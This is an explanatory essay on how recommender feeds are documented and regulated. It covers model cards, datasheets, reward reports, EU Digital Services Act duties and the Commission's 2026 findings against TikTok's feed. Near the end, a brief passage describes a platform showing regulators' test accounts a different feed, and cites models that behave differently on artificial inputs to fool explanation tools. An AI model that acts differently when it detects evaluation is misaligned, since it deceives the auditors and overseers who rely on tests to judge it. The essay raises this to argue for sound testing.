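*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of several standard documents proposed for machine-learning systems. A model card gives a single trained model's version, intended uses, training and test data, and accuracy for different groups of people. A card for the heavy ranking model behind Instagram's Explore page could report how well the predicted likes match what users of different ages did. Retrieval, scoring weights and written rules also affect what those users see, so the card could be accurate and still reveal little about the feed. A model retrained every hour has 8,760 versions a year, so its card would also go out of date quickly.

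*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a datasheet that records why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and who maintains it. For a feed, the most useful entries would be the actions that count as positive labels and the earlier ranking model that chose which posts users could act on. Readers would then know to expect position bias. But a datasheet doesn't describe the function a model learned from the data, and in the toy feed model, three different functions fit the same log equally well.

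*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) addresses systems whose outputs influence the data they later learn from. In a reward report, designers record the goal they chose, the measure that stands in for it and the failures they expect, and they add to the report whenever they change the system. One worked example is a film recommender. This form of documentation suits feeds best because it would include a dated entry for a decision such as Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions". But the report records what the designers intended, which may differ from what the trained model does.

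Meta's system cards describe a whole pipeline to the public. The card for Explore lists predictions and signals, but readers can't tell from these lists how much each prediction affects the order, or what the model has learned to do with a signal. If Meta has retrained the model every hour since it updated the card in June 2026, users in early November were seeing the output of a model more than 3,000 versions newer.

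A company could keep these documents accurate by treating the parts of the system that change often differently from those that rarely change. A list of stages needs updating only when engineers add or remove a stage. A description of the training data can state a rule, such as "the last 90 days of likes by users in the EU", while software logs the exact dates for each version. Measurements of behaviour need a sample of versions. The company might test 20 of the roughly 2,200 versions that hourly retraining produces in a quarter, and publish the range and average of the results.

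### What EU law requires

Model cards are voluntary, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires some other kinds of documentation. A few of its duties apply to online platforms in general, with an exemption for most small firms. The heavier ones apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 27, one of the general duties, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions (the text is reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). These must include the criteria that matter most in determining suggestions and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings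 as examples. A "parameter" here is therefore closer to a feature than to a learned parameter.

Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. In the toy feed, a version without profiling could ignore the user's past likes and sort posts by views alone, and one sentence would be enough to describe it completely.

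The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets this duty in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which it adopted in final form in September 2026. The guidelines advise platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards the profiling one. While a user has the non-profiling option switched on, the platform should stop collecting and processing her data to profile her.

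Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider how the design of the platform's recommender systems influences them. This requires a different kind of evidence from Article 27, because a platform could list all its main parameters correctly without knowing how its feed affects people.

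Article 37 of the Act requires platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their duties. Article 40 gives regulators access to data and lets them demand an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tested it. It also lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks. The Act therefore gives ordinary users a short text and reserves most of the evidence behind it for regulators, auditors and vetted researchers.

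### Why "relative importance" has no single answer

A hypothetical video feed shows how hard it is to comply with Article 27's wording. The feed scores each video using three predictions, weighted 5 for watching to the end, 10 for a like and 40 for a comment. The table shows one user's candidates.

| Video | Watching to the end | Like | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 | 5.2 |
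| Q | 0.82 × 5 = 4.1 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.010 × 40 = 0.4 | 5.0 |
| R | 0.84 × 5 = 4.2 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | 0.0125 × 40 = 0.5 | 4.9 |

A provider could truthfully call comments, watching to the end or likes the most important factor, depending on what it meant by "important". Comments have the largest scoring weight, watching to the end supplies 81 percent of the points, and likes determine the order of the three videos. If all three videos had the same chance of a like, R would come first and P last, while equalising either of the other predictions would leave the order unchanged.

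The answer also varies between users. For someone who never likes anything, the like prediction might be close to zero for every video and have no effect on the order, but the terms and conditions are the same for everyone. When the inputs behind the predictions are correlated, as past likes and past viewing are, no complete ranking of them by importance can be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining, as Caraker and colleagues proved.

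Article 27 also requires reasons. People chose the scoring weights, so they can explain them, for example by saying that comments are rare and need a large multiplier to have any effect. But gradient descent, rather than a person, set how heavily the trained model relies on past viewing, so the only accurate reason may be that this degree of reliance reduced the loss on the training data.

A provider could instead publish its scoring weights, the reasons for them and the results of a defined test. Suppose it takes 10,000 requests, gives every candidate video the same value for one prediction at a time, and counts how many of the top ten videos change. It repeats the test with 20 versions of the model. Equalising the prediction for likes changes between 2.2 and 3.4 videos on average, depending on the version. The range is 2.1 to 3.3 for watching to the end and 0.4 to 0.8 for comments.

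The ranges for likes and watching are almost the same, so the provider should report a tie. It could write, "Our estimates of how likely you are to like a video and to watch all of it affect your feed about equally. Our estimate of how likely you are to comment affects it less." It shouldn't shorten this to "liking a video matters as much as watching it", because the test changed the model's predictions, not the user's actions.

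### TikTok's risk report and the Commission's findings

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against very large platforms, announced preliminary findings that TikTok had breached it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

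The harm in this account comes from repetition. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. The finding doesn't require videos to become more extreme over time, so it is compatible with the study by Gong and colleagues, who found no rabbit holes of extreme content about mental health.

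TikTok itself had identified the risk in its 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The report uses the name "Concentrated Content" for material that may harm people through repeated viewing, but it gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also covers extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the category's risk as medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. Readers can't tell how much of either rating comes from repeated recommendations.

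A more basic problem is that the evidence for the lower rating doesn't show how well TikTok's main countermeasure works. That countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become harmful. The report cites removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so, as Isola points out, the removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also doesn't state how much repetition the models allow. For the tools that users can control, it reports how many people adopted them but not how their feeds changed.

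TikTok may have been able to measure this. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that TikTok had internally reviewed a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom it withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing the number of long runs of similar videos inside and outside the group would show how well the changes worked. Gathering evidence this way also raises an ethical problem, because the group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators have demanded answers from TikTok over his death.

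StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, which follows the Commission's press release, lists the evidence the Commission used: TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, its replies to requests for information, published research and interviews with experts. Officials told journalists that they had also analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design.

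The Commission concluded from this that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear. It also found that the "Not Interested" button may not be enough to change a feed. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, this is because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's express choice to see less of something. Officials added that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

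The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues partly supports this, since topics sometimes returned after accounts went back to watching them. But the button worked well for accounts that kept pressing it, and the experiment was too short to show whether the effect wears off over months. The Commission may have longer tests, but it keeps its testing methods secret, so outsiders can't yet compare those tests with the experiment.

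The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* quotes its request that TikTok "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content". The Commission also wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

Engineers could disable viewing time in at least three ways: setting the scoring weight for predicted viewing time to 0, removing past viewing from the model's inputs, or no longer using viewing time as a training label. If they did only the first, the model could still use a history of watching sad videos to predict likes for more of them. Even if they did all three, likes might carry some of the same information, because people mostly like videos they have watched. Measuring repeated content before and after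 the change would show whether it worked, whichever method TikTok chose.

TikTok rejects the findings. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) carries the company's statement to Reuters, which called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and a distortion of its platform's architecture, and said TikTok gives users direct control over what they see. The quoted passage doesn't identify the alleged errors. TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The findings were still preliminary on November 9, when Isola's analysis appeared.

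The investigation has already influenced proposed legislation. According to Martin, the Commission's proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could leave a loophole, because a platform might add a prediction based on user surveys but give it a scoring weight so small that it never changes the order. Regulators would need a removal test, like the one for the invented feed, to detect that the prediction has no effect.

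No fine under the Act has yet concerned a platform's account of how it ranks posts on social media. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach and three companies fined: the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress, and X. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for the misleading design of its blue checkmark, gaps in its public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. The checkmark was misleading because users could take a paid badge for proof of identity. The fine did not settle whether the badge raises a post's rank or whether X's description of its recommender system is true.

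### Four kinds of statement

Sorting the statements in documentation by the evidence they need makes them easier to check. The following division is a proposal, and neither the Act nor the standard documents above require it.

| Subject of the statement | Evidence needed | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system's design | Code, settings and logs from the running version | Which posts usually come first |
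| Its training | Records of the data, labels, loss and dates | Which of many possible functions the model learned |
| Its measured behaviour | A test with a stated sample, comparison and margin of error | The cause, and how later versions behave |
| The causes of that behaviour | An experiment that changes one suspected cause and keeps the rest the same | Other causes, and the company's motives |

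"Our algorithm shows you what matters to you" sounds like a statement about behaviour, but it names no version, test or comparison. It also suggests a cause, as if the system knew what mattered to each person. An invented service that releases a new model every two weeks could replace it with four sentences:

- Design: "On November 2, 2026, version 412 of our model predicted likes, comments and viewing time for up to 500 posts per request, and we sorted the posts by the weighted sum printed below, except for the 3 percent of users in experiments with other settings."
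- Training: "We trained version 412 to predict the likes, comments and viewing times of EU users from August 1 to October 31, 2026; about 2 percent of the records are missing, and none of them shows whether a post mattered to anyone."
- Behaviour: "From November 2 to 8, 2026, we asked 2,000 randomly chosen users of version 412 whether one post mattered to them, and 58 percent of those shown a top-ranked post said yes, compared with 52 percent of those shown a recent post, a difference of 6 points (95 percent interval: 2 to 10)."
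- Cause: "From November 9 to 15, 2026, we set the scoring weight for comments to 0 for half of 10,000 randomly chosen users of version 412, which lowered the share who said a top-ranked post mattered to them from 58 to 54 percent, a fall of 4 points (95 percent interval: 2 to 6)."

The behaviour sentence is the closest to the slogan but much weaker. The feed does slightly better than a list of recent posts, and 42 percent of people said the top-ranked post they saw didn't matter to them. Their answers are also a proxy, with the same kinds of side effects Milli and colleagues found when they re-ranked tweets by stated preference. If some users had ignored the question, the service would have to report how many.

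Users learn from the training sentence that the model never received a label for what matters, which is the fact they are least likely to guess. A company can publish that sentence without running any experiment.

The cause sentence shows that ranking by predicted comments had an effect. It doesn't explain why the model predicted comments on those posts, which would take interventions inside the model, or why the company ranks by comments. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that could lead a platform's recommendations away from independent advice, including advertising, engagement and promoting its own products. It also describes a gap between the design choices outsiders may observe and the objectives behind them. A rule that favours comments might serve conversation, revenue or both, so a claim about motive needs evidence such as memos and records of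 decisions. When a company has no experiment or record to support an explanation, it can write that the cause is unknown.

The same division applies to statements by regulators. An official told journalists that the Commission's tests of TikTok "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is right for statements about behaviour, since repeated videos are visible in a feed. The claim that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than the "Not Interested" button is about design or cause. Testing it requires TikTok's internal documents or an experiment that varies the two signals separately. EU tech chief Henna Virkkunen went further and said that TikTok serves more of the same every time a user scrolls or likes a video. A single like that produced no similar videos would disprove her statement, but not the Commission's written findings.

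### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Companies object that detailed documentation would give away trade secrets. The objection is strongest for exact details of design, such as the curves and thresholds that Google's Hyung-Jin Kim wanted to keep from competitors. A survey result or a count of repeated videos gives competitors much less to copy. The Act already lets platforms remove confidential information from the risk and audit reports they publish. Platforms can also object to a researcher's data request to protect trade secrets, but they must then propose another way to provide the data. X published scoring weights in August 2026, which suggests that the objection doesn't apply equally to every number.

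Gaming is harder to deal with because it can make a true statement false. If the toy feed's owner announced that views raise a post's score, people could buy fake views, and the link between views and what users enjoy would weaken. The risk depends on how precise the statement is and how easily someone can fake the signal. Telling users that the feed counts views reveals little that spammers couldn't guess, but publishing a spam filter's threshold lets them stay just below it.

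The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't tune their systems to pass. A platform that recognised the test accounts could show them a more varied feed, much as the models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* behaved differently on artificial inputs. But secrecy makes the tests hard for anyone else to evaluate. The Commission could publish each testing method after it has finished using it, and keep only the next one secret.

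The effort a measurement takes depends mostly on who does it. Commission officials said they had spent two and a half years building their means of investigation, and repeating earlier TikTok audits took Mosnar and colleagues months. A large platform already keeps logs and runs experiments on live traffic, so an extra measurement takes it much less effort. Testing every hourly version would still be unreasonable, which is another reason to sample them. A small service may have too few users for a precise experiment, but it can still publish the sentences about its design and training, and drop the claim that its feed shows people what matters to them.
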